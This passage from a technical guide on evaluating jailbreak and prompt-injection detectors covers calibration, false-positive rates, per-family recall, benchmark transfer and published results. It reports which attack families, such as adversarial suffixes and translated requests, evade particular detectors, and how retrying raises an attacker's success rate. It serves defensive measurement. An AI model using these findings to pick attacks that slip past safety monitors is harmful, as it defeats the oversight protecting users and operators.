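Borrowing a value of ρ carries some risk because ρ depends on both the model and the benchmark. It varied from 0.007 to 0.073 across most systems on SWE-bench. Detectors may differ even more, since one can miss a family of attacks that another catches easily. A high ρ can also have causes other than a shared template. Qiu found a correlation of 0.40 when grouping maths problems by subject and difficulty, and the inflated variance disappeared once every draw had the same mix of the two. A detector team can likewise fix the mix of languages or prompt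 lengths before estimating how much families matter.

### Pooled recall, the mean over families and the worst family

Pooled recall is the share of all test attacks that the detector catches. The mean over families is the average of the recalls for each family, regardless of size. The company's families are all the same size, so both figures are the same, at 90%. The detector's recall on the worst family is 45%.

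Suppose the company had collected 200 prompts from one of the families instead of 20, and the detector's recall on every family had stayed the same.

| Test set | Pooled recall | Mean over families | Worst family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 prompts from each family | 90% | 90% | 45% |
| 200 from family 1, 20 from each other | 95% | 90% | 45% |
| 200 from family 10, 20 from each other | 69% | 90% | 45% |

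Pooled recall changes by 26 points with no change to the detector. It estimates the share of attacks the detector would catch if real attacks came in the same mix as the test set. Public collections rarely match the real mix, because the size of an attack family in them often depends on how easily a program could generate more examples.

The mean over families estimates recall on a method drawn at random from methods like those tested. It suits a company that has no idea which methods attackers will use. But a family of two prompts counts as much as a family of two hundred, so small families make the mean noisy. If the company knows something about its attackers, it can weight the families by their expected shares of attacks. If half of all attacks came from family 10 and the rest were spread evenly over the other families, recall would be 70%.

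Medical researchers face the same choice when they assign whole hospitals or villages to a treatment. *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials* distinguishes the average effect over participants from the average over clusters, and notes that the two can differ when outcomes or effects depend on cluster size. *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials* defines the cluster average so that each cluster has equal weight. Outcomes are likely to depend on family size in attack collections too, because red-teamers who find a method that works tend to write more variants of it. The largest families may therefore be the ones that detectors miss most.

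Unequal family sizes also make pooled recall less precise. The design effect then depends on the average size of the family that a randomly chosen prompt belongs to, Σk²/Σk, which is larger than the ordinary average. With 200 prompts in one family and 20 in each of the other nine, that size is 115 and the design effect is about 35. After the addition of 180 prompts to one family, the 380 prompts count as 11 independent ones, fewer than the original 200 did.

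The worst family shows what an attacker could achieve by finding the most effective method and using only that. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 20 prompts. After a Bonferroni correction for looking at ten families, the interval for family 10 is 20% to 73%, so the family is clearly harder than average, but the company can't say by how much. A method outside the test may be harder still.

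### False alarms per check and per task

The unit matters for false alarms too, because a single one can stop an agent's whole task. Suppose a harmless task involves n checks, each with a false-positive rate of p. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Gao calculates that a 5% rate per check becomes 22.6% per task with 5 checks, 40.1% with 10 and 64.2% with 20.

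Checks within one task are seldom independent, since they often involve the same documents and tools. If a task has n checks, each with a false alarm rate of p, the share of tasks with at least one false alarm can be anywhere from p to np, capped at 100%. With a 5% rate and ten checks, it is 5% if the false alarms always occur together in the same tasks, and 50% if no task has more than one. More data on single inputs can't narrow that range, so the team has to count false alarms by task.

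A company that wants false alarms to stop at most 1% of tasks could set the threshold for a 0.1% false-alarm rate per check, which is strict enough for ten checks however the false alarms are correlated. If they were independent, the permitted rate would rise only to 0.1005%. But if they tend to occur together, 0.1% is stricter than necessary and lowers recall. Calibrating on the highest score in each task avoids having to guess how the false alarms are correlated, but it leaves a smaller sample. If the company's 500 calibration prompts had come from 50 tasks of ten checks each, it would have only 50 independent scores, and a 1% limit requires 299.

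### Attackers who retry

An attacker who can retry needs only one prompt to get past the detector. At 90% recall and ten tries, the chance of that is anywhere from 10% to 100%, depending on how the detector's misses are related, so we can infer almost nothing about it from per-prompt recall alone. The per-family results narrow this range if we assume that the detector catches each prompt independently at its family's measured rate.

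| Ten tries | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|
| All from one family, chosen at random | 34% |
| A new random family for each try | 65% |
| One from each of the ten families | 73% |
| All from family 10 | over 99.9% |

Correlation within families helps the company only if the attacker keeps rewording the same idea instead of changing methods. Suspending an account at the first flag also helps, because an attacker with one account then has to succeed on the first try, which brings the chance of success back to 10%.

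Anyone reporting results from repeated attempts therefore needs to state what they counted. Gao's main detection rates on AgentDojo count a case as detected if the monitor flags at least one of its unsafe attempts. If each case had ten independent unsafe attempts, a monitor that catches half of attempts would detect 99.9% of cases, even though many of those attempts would have succeeded. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, a total of 1,640, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses, so readers can't calculate the rate per response.

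Intervals are also harder to correct when a model gets repeated attempts. Qiu scored a model on whether at least one of 16 attempts solved a problem. With ten templates, the widened intervals covered the true value only 76% of the time, compared with 93% for single attempts. Qiu advises labelling such intervals as uncalibrated.

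## Check whether the threshold holds on other traffic and other attacks

The company measured 90% recall and a 0.8% false-positive rate on new prompts of the same kind it had used to set the threshold. Both rates can change when the assistant gets new users or attackers adopt new methods. A poor result on new data has three common causes, and each needs a different fix. The company may have had too little calibration data to set the threshold, the scores may not separate attacks from harmless inputs at a low false-positive rate, or the threshold may not suit the new data.

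### Three failures in one audit

Gao distinguishes these failures and found all three in an audit of monitors that read a language model's activations. The monitors had four tasks: recognising high-stakes requests, and predicting whether a model will refuse, whether an agent will carry out an injected instruction on the AgentDojo benchmark, and whether a web-browsing agent will fail. Gao used the order-statistic bound to set each threshold so that, with 95% confidence, the false-alarm rate would be at most 5% or 10%.

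| Task | Independent calibration cases | AUROC | 5% budget: FPR, recall | 10% budget: FPR, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 69 | 0.945 | 1.0%, 50% | 2.0%, 65% |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.934 | 1.8%, 72% | 8.7%, 78% |
| Injected instructions | 100 | 0.803 | 0%, 5% | 18.7%, 53% |
| Browser tasks | 23 | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold |

With too little calibration data, either no threshold can be set or the realized FPR falls far below the budget. Even a 10% budget needs 29 calibration cases, and there were only 23 browser cases, so no threshold could be set for them. The 69 high-stakes requests were barely enough for a 5% budget. The resulting threshold flags only 1 in 70 new harmless cases on average, which leaves most of the budget unused and lowers recall.

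When the scores separate positives from negatives poorly, recall is low even if the realized FPR is within budget, and more calibration data hardly helps. For refusals, Gao also tried thresholds without the 95% safety margin. At the 5% budget, recall rose only from 72% to 75%, so even unlimited calibration data would have left about a quarter of the refusals undetected. For the injected instructions, the 5% threshold raised no false alarms but caught only 2 of 38 positives.

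When a threshold doesn't hold on other data, the realized FPR differs from the target by more than sampling error can explain. This seems to have happened for injected instructions, where the FPR was 18.7% against a target of 10%.

### Whether chance could explain 18.7%

The 10% threshold for injected instructions was the fifth-highest of 100 calibration scores, which should have kept the true FPR below 8.9% with 95% confidence. On the test, the monitor raised false alarms on 14 of 75 cases (19%). Another monitor, which combined activations with the visible text, raised them on 15 (20%).

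Chance could have raised the number of false alarms in two ways. The calibration scores might have been unusually low, making the threshold too low, and the 75 test cases might have been unusually prone to false alarms. Gao's check allows for both. If the calibration and test cases come from the same population, the true FPR of a threshold at the fifth-highest of 100 calibration scores follows a Beta(5, 96) distribution, with a mean of 5/101. For any given true FPR, the number of false alarms in 75 cases is binomial. Averaging over the possible rates gives a beta-binomial distribution, under which the probability of 14 or more false alarms is 0.17%. A binomial test at the average rate would have given about 1 in 60,000, which overstates the evidence because the test does not account for chance variation in the calibration sample.

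Chance is therefore a poor explanation. The 0.17% would still be significant after a Bonferroni correction for up to 28 comparisons, and Gao's main table has fewer. But the check doesn't show what differed between the calibration and test cases. The overrun also depends on counting ten attempts as one case. When Gao recalibrated using only the first attempt at each case, the realized FPR was 8.8% for a text-only monitor and 11.8% for the combined one, but there were only 34 test cases.

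The company can run the same check on a new source of traffic. Its threshold is the sixth-highest of 500 calibration scores, so the true FPR follows a Beta(6, 495) distribution. If the new traffic resembles the old, 24 or more false alarms in 1,000 harmless prompts would occur less than 5% of the time. A count of 15 would exceed the false-alarm budget but would be only weak evidence that the traffic had changed.

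### From curated prompts to real users

Many developers calibrate on curated public prompts because these are easy to get and seldom contain attacks. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that its detector, MTK, catches 95% of jailbreaks at a 5% false-positive rate. MTK tracks which known harmless and malicious prompts have activations closest to a new prompt's at each layer of the model. Zhang and colleagues took their harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and used 200 of them to set the thresholds for the rival detectors they tested.

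Tehabsim and colleagues tested whether such thresholds hold on prompts from real chatbot users. They set thresholds for a 5% FPR on 200 Dolly prompts, then ran each detector on 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat. The table shows the realized FPR for detectors attached to four language models. On other Dolly prompts, MTK's rate stayed close to 5%.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
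|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe (compares gradients) | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect (looks for signs of refusal) | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Perplexity (flags improbable text) | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

With 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could produce a realized FPR of up to about 9%. Sixteen of the 20 results are higher, and most remain too high to attribute to chance after correction for multiple comparisons. On WildChat, another collection of real conversations, 19 of the 20 thresholds produced an FPR above 5%.

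The Dolly threshold is too low because Dolly prompts score lower than real users' prompts. The small size of the calibration set doesn't explain the problem, since the realized FPR was lower when Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat. Hidden attacks weren't the main cause either, since removing WildChat prompts with obvious jailbreak wording changed little. For MTK and the linear probe, another reason Dolly prompts score low is that 300 of the detectors' 800 harmless reference examples also came from Dolly. Leave-one-dataset-out tests are used to detect this kind of source effect on a detector's accuracy, but here it distorted the threshold.

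Biswas set thresholds for a 1% FPR on standalone prompts, kept them for other kinds of input, and found errors in both directions. The last two columns below are for documents with hidden instructions that change what the model does, such as making it answer in code.

| Detector | FPR, documents | FPR, prompts with trigger words | AUROC, hidden instructions | Recall, hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
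| ProtectAI-v2 | 39.7% | 46.0% | 0.424 | 31% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 14.5% | 19.2% | 0.625 | 31% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 2.7% | 13.0% | 0.585 | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as a judge | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.909 | 20% |

ProtectAI-v2's threshold is far too low for documents, and its AUROC is below 0.5, so harmless documents tend to score higher than those with attacks. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms but lose what little recall it has. The Qwen judge's threshold is too high, since it uses only a tenth of the false-positive budget. Biswas calls this purely a calibration failure. A lower threshold would probably catch more attacks, but an AUROC of 0.909 doesn't establish how many more at a 1% FPR.

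Sometimes only the threshold needs to change. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a detector for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The detector flags inputs with an unusually low value of a statistic called the acceptance rate. Harmless summarisation tasks have lower acceptance rates than harmless maths or coding tasks, because a summary can continue in more ways. A threshold that flags 1% of maths problems could therefore flag many more summaries. But inputs with the trigger had far lower average rates than all four kinds of harmless input tested, so resetting the threshold is enough.

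### High AUROC, low recall

Tehabsim and colleagues then recalibrated the detectors on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts. MTK's realized FPR on other ToxicChat prompts was between 3.2% and 5.4%. Its average recall across twelve attack families fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama-2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama-3. The earlier recall was higher partly because the threshold was so low that the detector also flagged many harmless prompts.

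The averages conceal families that MTK almost never caught, even though it ranked them well above most harmless prompts.

| Model | Attack family | AUROC | Recall at the 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | SAA (adds an adversarial suffix) | 0.942 | 11.4% |
| Llama-2 | Zulu (translates the request) | 0.902 | 3.4% |
| Llama-3 | SAA | 0.918 | 0.2% |
| Mistral | AutoDAN (evolves jailbreak templates) | 0.925 | 10.8% |
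| Mistral | DrAttack (splits the request into parts) | 0.928 | 12.4% |
| Mistral | SAA | 0.981 | 100% |

On Llama-2, a slightly lower threshold would have raised recall on SAA from 11.4% to 100%, and the FPR only from 5.4% to 7.6%. With 500 SAA prompts and 500 harmless prompts, that means flagging 443 more SAA prompts and 11 more harmless ones, so the scores of these prompts must lie between the two thresholds.

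| Score range | Harmless prompts | SAA prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Above the higher threshold | 27 | 57 |
| Between the two thresholds | 11 | 443 |
| Below the lower threshold | 462 | 0 |

The harmless scores cover a wide range with a long upper tail. The SAA scores cluster inside that tail, with 89% of them in a narrow band that contains only 2% of the harmless prompts. Lowering the threshold from the top of the band to the bottom therefore catches 443 more attacks and adds 11 false alarms.

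The AUROC is high because 92% of the harmless prompts score below every SAA prompt. If harmless and attack scores followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.942 would give about 73% recall at a 5.4% FPR and 79% at 7.6%. A reader who assumes bell curves will badly misjudge recall on a family like SAA.

Measured recall is also unstable because of where the spike falls. Calibrating on 1,000 harmless prompts leaves the true FPR uncertain by more than a percentage point in either direction, so a different sample might have put the threshold inside the band and multiplied the reported recall. The miss on Llama-3 was stable.

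The original SAA prompts share one underlying request, so Tehabsim and colleagues also applied the attack to 850 different requests. MTK caught 11.2% of these with the suffix on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3. It caught 93.5% and 96.9% of the same requests without the suffix, so the suffix lowers the scores on other requests too.

Other detectors missed SAA because they ranked it badly. HiddenDetect's AUROC for SAA on Llama-3 was 0.090, so harmless prompts nearly always scored higher than the attacks, and no usable threshold would help. Tehabsim and colleagues call this a ranking failure, and they call MTK's low recall despite a high AUROC an operating-point failure. An operator who must keep false alarms to 5% misses the attacks in both cases, but one who can accept about two percentage points more could catch the whole SAA family with MTK on Llama-2. Low recall despite a high AUROC was common.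 Excluding perplexity, 11 of 16 combinations of detector and model had an AUROC of at least 0.85 but recall below 20% on at least one family of 50 or more prompts.

Training a detector to maximise AUROC can therefore make it worse at the FPR budget where it will be used. Gao retrained the refusal monitor to maximise only the area under the part of the ROC curve where the FPR is at most 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but recall at the 10% budget rose from 78% to 81% and the realized FPR fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Gao ran this exploratory analysis after seeing test results, and a version aimed at a 5% FPR lowered recall from 72% to 57%.

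### One detector, three benchmarks

Attacks can change, as traffic can. Liu compared fifteen prompt-injection detectors on BIPIA, which hides instructions in emails, tables and code answers, and on two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. For the agent benchmarks, Liu ran the recorded tool calls that solve each task and saved the attack-free outputs. Liu then planted attacks in the data, repeated the calls, and labelled an output as injected if it had changed. Searching for the attack text would have been less reliable, because AgentDojo rearranges the lines of long texts.

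The table gives recall at a 1% FPR for six of the detectors, and their FPR on harmless tool outputs at the default threshold of 0.5.

| Detector | Recall, BIPIA | Recall, AgentDojo | Recall, τ-bench | FPR, AgentDojo | FPR, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 29.5% | 11.0% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 6.5% | 46.2% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 10.6% | 4.4% |
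| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 30.1% | 66.9% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

Liu set each 1% threshold on the same harmless data used for the evaluation and notes that this favours the detectors. Because each benchmark had its own threshold, PIGuard's fall from 95.1% to 2.1% can't be due to a threshold that didn't carry over. Its scores don't separate AgentDojo's attacks from harmless outputs at a 1% FPR. At its default threshold, PIGuard catches about 74% of the attacks but also flags 20% of the harmless outputs in the same test. An operator who reused a threshold from BIPIA could have this poor separation as well as a threshold that doesn't carry over.

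Liu used Kendall's τ to measure whether detector rankings carry over from one benchmark to another. It is 1 if every pair of detectors is in the same order on both benchmarks, −1 if every pair is reversed, and 0 if half the pairs are in the same order. For recall at a 1% FPR, it was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench, and 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks. None of these differs significantly from zero, though a test with fifteen detectors could miss a moderate correlation. For the FPR on tool outputs, it was 0.67 between the two agent benchmarks, which means that about five pairs in six were in the same order on both.

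Detectors can keep the same ranking across benchmarks while their false-alarm rates change. At the same threshold, Prismor flagged 6.5% of harmless outputs on AgentDojo and 46.2% on τ-bench. Liu's result supports using one agent benchmark to rule out detectors that raise many false alarms, but an operator still has to measure the rate on its own tool outputs. Tests on ordinary text, where ProtectAI-v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, can't replace that measurement.

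Liu then searched the training data of the two detectors whose developers had published enough of it. PIGuard's training data contains 1,116 full BIPIA inputs. It includes none of the attacks in the BIPIA test, but those attacks come from the same generator as the training attacks and are embedded in the same kinds of text, so the 95.1% was measured on data similar to what PIGuard was trained on. Horizon-Labs had the highest recall on both agent benchmarks. Liu found no overlap between its training data and the attacks in those benchmarks, though the training data does include instructions planted in tool outputs.

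Liu concludes that the form of the training inputs matters more than having seen the attack text. One comparison supports this directly. PIGuard had trained on 53 of the 62 attack instructions planted in τ-bench, but only as short standalone prompts. It caught 52.1% of the outputs containing those instructions and 55.8% of the outputs containing the other nine. The comparison is fair because every output has the same format, but nine instructions are so few that a modest benefit from training could easily go undetected. Liu also searched only for verbatim copies, so may have missed paraphrases.

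Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, found the same instability with detectors they trained. They also tested the ProtectAI-v2 scanner used in LLM Guard, a commercial-style toolkit. At a 5% FPR, it caught 33.3% of attacks on a standard injection benchmark, more than any of their own detectors in the comparison. On a set whose harmless prompts contained words typical of attacks, it caught 0.3% of attacks at a 5% FPR and none at a 1% FPR. On that set, a simple classifier based on word frequencies had the highest macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for attacks and harmless prompts, but a fine-tuned language model, DeBERTa, had higher recall at a 1% FPR (35% against 23%). DeBERTa's recall at a 5% FPR averaged 60% over three random splits of the training data, with a standard deviation of 37 points, so its rank could change after retraining.

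Temperature scaling can't improve the recall figures that Akinrele and Gowda report, although they suggest testing it because they suspect that poorly calibrated probabilities cause the low recall. They read recall off each test set's own ROC curve, which depends only on the order of the scores, and temperature scaling doesn't change that order. The low recall therefore means that the scores separate the classes poorly. Temperature scaling could still help a threshold chosen in advance carry over to other data, but they didn't measure that.

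### Calibrate on the traffic in use

Recalibrating on real users' prompts brought MTK back to roughly its 5% budget, and thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either. A company that hasn't launched could start with ToxicChat or WildChat and recalibrate once it has its own traffic. The main work is reading the highest-scoring prompts for hidden attacks.

This repair doesn't change the detector's scores, so it can't recover a family like SAA on Llama-3. Doing so requires changing the detector, which can lower recall on other attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's malicious reference examples with prompts resembling SAA and recalibrated. On Llama-3, recall on SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average recall on the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, recall on SAA fell from 43.8% to 32.4%, and average recall on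 the others fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. A team that patches a detector for one attack therefore needs to retest it on all the others.

### Separate thresholds for separate sources

Suppose 80% of the company's harmless inputs are chat messages and 20% are uploaded documents. One threshold gives an FPR of 0.5% on chat and 3% on documents, or 1% overall. If documents grow to half the traffic, the overall rate rises to 1.75%, even though the rate for each source stays the same. If each source instead has its own threshold, set to give an FPR of 1%, the overall rate stays at 1% for any mix. Separate thresholds are also a remedy in more extreme cases, such as the Gemini probes that flagged most long inputs at a threshold suited to short ones.

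Each source then needs its own calibration set of at least 299 harmless inputs for a 1% budget. With ten sources and 95% confidence in all ten thresholds together, the minimum rises to 528 each, or 5,280 in total. Small sources may never produce that many. In Gao's AgentDojo test, the text-only monitor's two false alarms at the 5% budget both came from tasks in the messaging app Slack. They made up 2 of 75 cases overall but 2 of 14 Slack cases, and 14 cases are too few to set or check a threshold for Slack alone.

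Separate thresholds also leave recall uneven. If attacks hidden in documents are harder to distinguish from benign documents, recall at a 1% FPR will be lower for those attacks, and attackers who notice will use documents. Giving the detector a label for the input's source has a similar limit. Labelling τ-bench outputs as tool results lowered the Sheltron detector's FPR at its default threshold from 85.6% to 4.4%. But Liu found that recall at a 1% FPR rose only from 92.3% to 95.2%, and that on AgentDojo the label lowered recall from 30.3% to 20.1%.

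### Recalibrate regularly

Retraining a detector changes its scores, and traffic also changes over time. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes a method from Cisco for keeping the meaning of a threshold the same across releases. For every new version, the method converts raw scores to a fixed scale on which 0.3 corresponds to a 1% FPR, 0.5 to 0.1% and 0.7 to 0.01%. It needs only harmless data, which Berlin considers easier to collect and more stable than attack data.

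The number of harmless inputs needed is roughly

n = 4 / (r²p)

where p is the target FPR and r is the acceptable relative error. To keep a 1% rate between 0.75% and 1.25%, a team needs about 6,400 harmless inputs for each release. For a 0.1% rate with the same relative error, it needs 64,000. These thresholds aim for the target itself, so a team that needs confidence in an upper limit should still use the order-statistic rule.

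Berlin tested the method on credit-card fraud, using 59,706 legitimate transactions for calibration and 139,315 others for checking. At a target FPR of 0.1%, the realized rate was 0.1005%. Since both sets came from a random split of the same data, the test shows that the arithmetic works on stable traffic, but not how quickly a threshold goes out of date. The Dolly results show that harmless inputs can differ a great deal between sources.

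The company can monitor its FPR between recalibrations with fairly little work, because it only needs to review flagged inputs. If the detector flags 1,200 of 100,000 inputs in a week, and 150 of 200 randomly chosen flags are harmless, then about 900 of the flags were false alarms, which gives an FPR of about 0.9%. A fall in recall is much harder to notice, because the missed attacks are among the 98,800 inputs that nobody reviewed.

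In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) try to detect such a fall without labels. They train small probes on a safety classifier's internal state to estimate how likely each verdict is to be wrong, and a monitor raises an alarm when likely errors become more frequent. In simulations with the classifier Llama-Guard-3, they added harmful content from a category that the probes had not seen, steadily raising its share of traffic from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. The monitor detected all ten categories, at a median share of 11.5%, by which point about 420 items from the new category had arrived. A campaign that stays at 1% of traffic would be a harder test.

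After an alarm, their system requests labels for a limited number of items and updates the probes. This restored the earlier performance, within set tolerances, in 79 of 100 simulated episodes. A larger supply of labels raised that to 87, and the remaining episodes required retraining the classifier. The 100 episodes came from only ten categories, so the success rate on a new category is less certain than one would expect from 100 episodes.

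Resetting the threshold on fresh harmless data keeps false alarms within the set limit as attacks change, but recall can still fall. The company therefore also needs a supply of new labelled attacks to measure recall, because recall on last year's attacks may not predict recall on new ones.

### Test more than one operating point

One score can support several actions. Berlin's example is blocking inputs at a 0.1% FPR, sending an alert at 1% and passing cases on for review at 10%. Even a company that only blocks can learn from measuring recall at several thresholds above and below its own. With MTK on Llama-2, that would have shown the jump in recall on SAA between 5.4% and 7.6%, and the drop in average recall over the twelve families from 57.0% at the 5% budget to 12.5% at the 1% budget.

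The strictest operating point determines how much calibration data the team needs. The team still has to name its intended threshold beforehand, because choosing the lower MTK threshold for its 100% recall on SAA would be tuning on the test set.

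## Write the report, and read other people's

The company now has its counts, intervals and results by family, and must decide what to publish. Other developers' reports are only partly useful as a guide, because many give a recall figure but omit information needed to interpret it, such as the number of prompts or the false-positive rate.

### What developers publish

Goehausen and Sousa collected published results for the detectors that compete with theirs. F1 and recall were reported most often, and the false-positive rate least often. F1 can't replace the false-positive rate because it depends on what share of inputs are attacks. Their detector has an F1 of 93% on its own test set, but would have 67% in traffic where 1% of inputs are attacks.

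The table below compares six sets of published results. Two come from Meta's model cards for *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, which detects attacks, and *Llama Guard 4 12B*, which filters harmful content. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* documents a check that uses a language model to judge whether an agent's tool calls fit the user's request. In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) trained an injection detector and tested it at very low false-positive rates. The last two rows cover Anthropic's production classifiers, which Cunningham and colleagues describe, and the Gemini probe that Kramár and colleagues selected.

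| Detector | Main figures | Threshold rule | Benign data and sample size | Intervals | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 97.5% recall at 1% FPR, English | 1% FPR, value not given | Private, size not given | None | AUROC by language group |
| Llama Guard 4 | 69% recall, 11% FPR, English | Not given | In-house, size not given | None | By language group and image input |
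| OpenAI's check (GPT-4.1 mini) | 98.6% recall at 1% FPR | 1% FPR, value not given | 500 synthetic traces, plus 500 with attacks | None | None |
| PromptShield | 94.8% recall at 1% FPR, 65.3% at 0.1% | Target FPR on the evaluation data | Public chats and application prompts, about 24,000 items with attacks | None in main results | By kind of traffic |
| Anthropic's classifiers | 1 serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts, 0.05% of traffic flagged | 0.1% of WildChat in research versions | One month of real traffic | None with these counts | By system version |
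| Gemini probe | 8.6% of short attacks missed, 0.7% FPR on short ordinary prompts | Weighted error on validation data | Four benign test sets, sizes in an appendix | Left out of main table | By test set, nine in all |

Kramár and colleagues give the most useful breakdown, because it shows which kinds of input cause trouble. Jacob and colleagues are unusually open about a flaw in their method. They accepted any threshold whose false-positive rate came within 25% of the target, and say that in retrospect they should have chosen the threshold on validation data. There is also little evidence behind their strictest target, 0.05%, which would have allowed only 12 false alarms even if all 24,000 items had been harmless.

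### The same detector at 71%, 21% and 13%

Recall at a 1% false-positive rate (FPR) means little unless readers know the test set. For the first Prompt Guard, Meta originally reported 71% recall at about 1% FPR, but it reports 21.2% on the private benchmark it built for version 2. Jacob and colleagues measured 12.8% on their own benchmark, also at about 1% FPR, counting an input as detected only if the model labelled it an injection.

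Version 2's recall also differs between sources. Meta reports 97.5% on its private benchmark, while Liu measured between 10% and 69% on three public ones, both at a 1% false positive rate. Each result could be right for its own data, but Meta gives too little detail to explain the difference. The 97.5% could be 39 attacks caught out of 40, with a confidence interval of 87% to nearly 100%, or 3,900 out of 4,000, with an interval of 97.0% to 97.9%.

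Figures also lose their context as people copy them. Meta's card labels the 97.5% as an English result. Groq, which hosts the model, lists it on its page *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* as "97.5% recall at 1% false positive rate", without the language. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025), Meta's own paper on the detector, gives an AUROC of 0.98 where the card has 0.998. One of the two is presumably a typo. An AUROC of 0.98 means that the detector orders 2% of pairs wrongly, compared with 0.2% at 0.998.

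### A recall of zero next to an AUROC of 0.943

In OpenAI's results with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge, the AUROC is 0.943 and precision is 98.2% at 80% recall, but recall at a 1% false-positive rate is zero. These figures are compatible. On 500 attacks and 500 harmless traces, 98.2% precision at 80% recall means seven or eight false alarms, a false-positive rate of about 1.5%, while a 1% limit allows only five. Recall therefore jumps from zero to at least 80% when the limit rises by two or three false alarms, probably because several harmless traces share the model's highest confidence score with most of the attacks.

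A developer who read only the recall column would reject a model that might be usable at a 2% limit. The page also shows an example configuration with a threshold of 0.7 but gives no model's recall or false-positive rate at that threshold, so someone who copies the example doesn't know which operating point they have chosen.

Some published metrics can't be converted into an operating point. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes an internal test in which the model gets several policies at once and counts as accurate only if it is right about all of them. A classifier that was right 95% of the time on each of five policies, independently, would score 77%, and that score wouldn't show whether its errors were misses or false alarms.

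*Llama Guard* (2023), the paper on the first version of Meta's filter, reports an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.945 on Meta's own test set and 0.626 on ToxicChat. This measure depends on the share of harmful prompts in the dataset, so part of the drop could come from a difference in that share and not from worse detection.

### Rare events without intervals

Cunningham and colleagues report that the rate of serious jailbreaks fell across four versions of their system, and conclude that the final version is the most robust. Red-teamers found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the last-generation version (18.7 per million) and 1 in 198,000 on the final version (5.1 per million).

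The counts alone are weak evidence that the new system has a lower true rate. Even if every attempt were independent, the 95% intervals would be 10 to 32 per million for the old system and 0.1 to 28 for the new one. If both had the same true rate, a split at least this favourable to the new system would occur about 15% of the time. Red-teamers refine one idea over many attempts, so the attempts aren't independent and the real uncertainty is larger. Other evidence in the paper also favours the new system, though. Four of the jailbreaks on the old system got detailed answers to all eight target questions, and none on the new one did.

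The choice of baseline also matters. The paper compares the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported for an earlier system, a fall of almost 90%. But its comparison table lists 0.073% for the last-generation system, and 0.038% and 0.036% for the two intermediate versions, both lower than the final system's rate.

In the same paper, Cunningham and colleagues compared probes with other classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work had never been used in training. This practice is worth copying because it keeps each person's favourite tricks on one side of the split, much as a family split does. But they weakened the test slightly by using those same exchanges to choose the weights for combining two classifiers, although equal weights did almost as well for their best pair.

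### Sample sizes hidden in the decimals

A reader can sometimes work out a missing sample size from the reported rates. Kramár and colleagues report false-positive rates on harmless multi-turn conversations about security, including 1.64%, 3.28%, 4.92% and 11.48%. These are 1, 2, 3 and 7 out of 61, and every other rate in the column is also a multiple of 1/61, so the set probably has 61 conversations. If so, the selected probe's rate of 11.48% has a confidence interval of 6% to 22%.

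The same trick works on *Prompt Guard*, a page in Mozilla.ai's documentation that lists test results for Prompt Guard 2. Its table has columns for the threshold, the test software, the source of each figure and possible contamination, which is more than most vendors provide, but no column for sample size. It lists a recall of 0.973214, or 109/112, on a set of attempts to extract a password, and a false-positive rate of 0.0315789, or 3/95, on harmless prompts with suspicious words. The sets could have 112 and 95 prompts, or multiples of those numbers. If the second set has 95, the interval for the false-positive rate is 1% to 9%.

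Rounded percentages can leave the size of a test set unclear. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports 99.53% recall, 0.00% false positives and 99.82% accuracy for a filter that cleans tool outputs. These figures imply that about 38% of the test items were attacks, but not how many items there were. They fit 1 miss in 213 attacks with about 340 harmless items, or 10 misses in 2,130 attacks with about 3,400. By the rule of three, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 0.9% in the first case and 0.09% in the second. Reporting the false positives as a count, such as "0 of 340" or "0 of 3,400", would have shown which limit applies.

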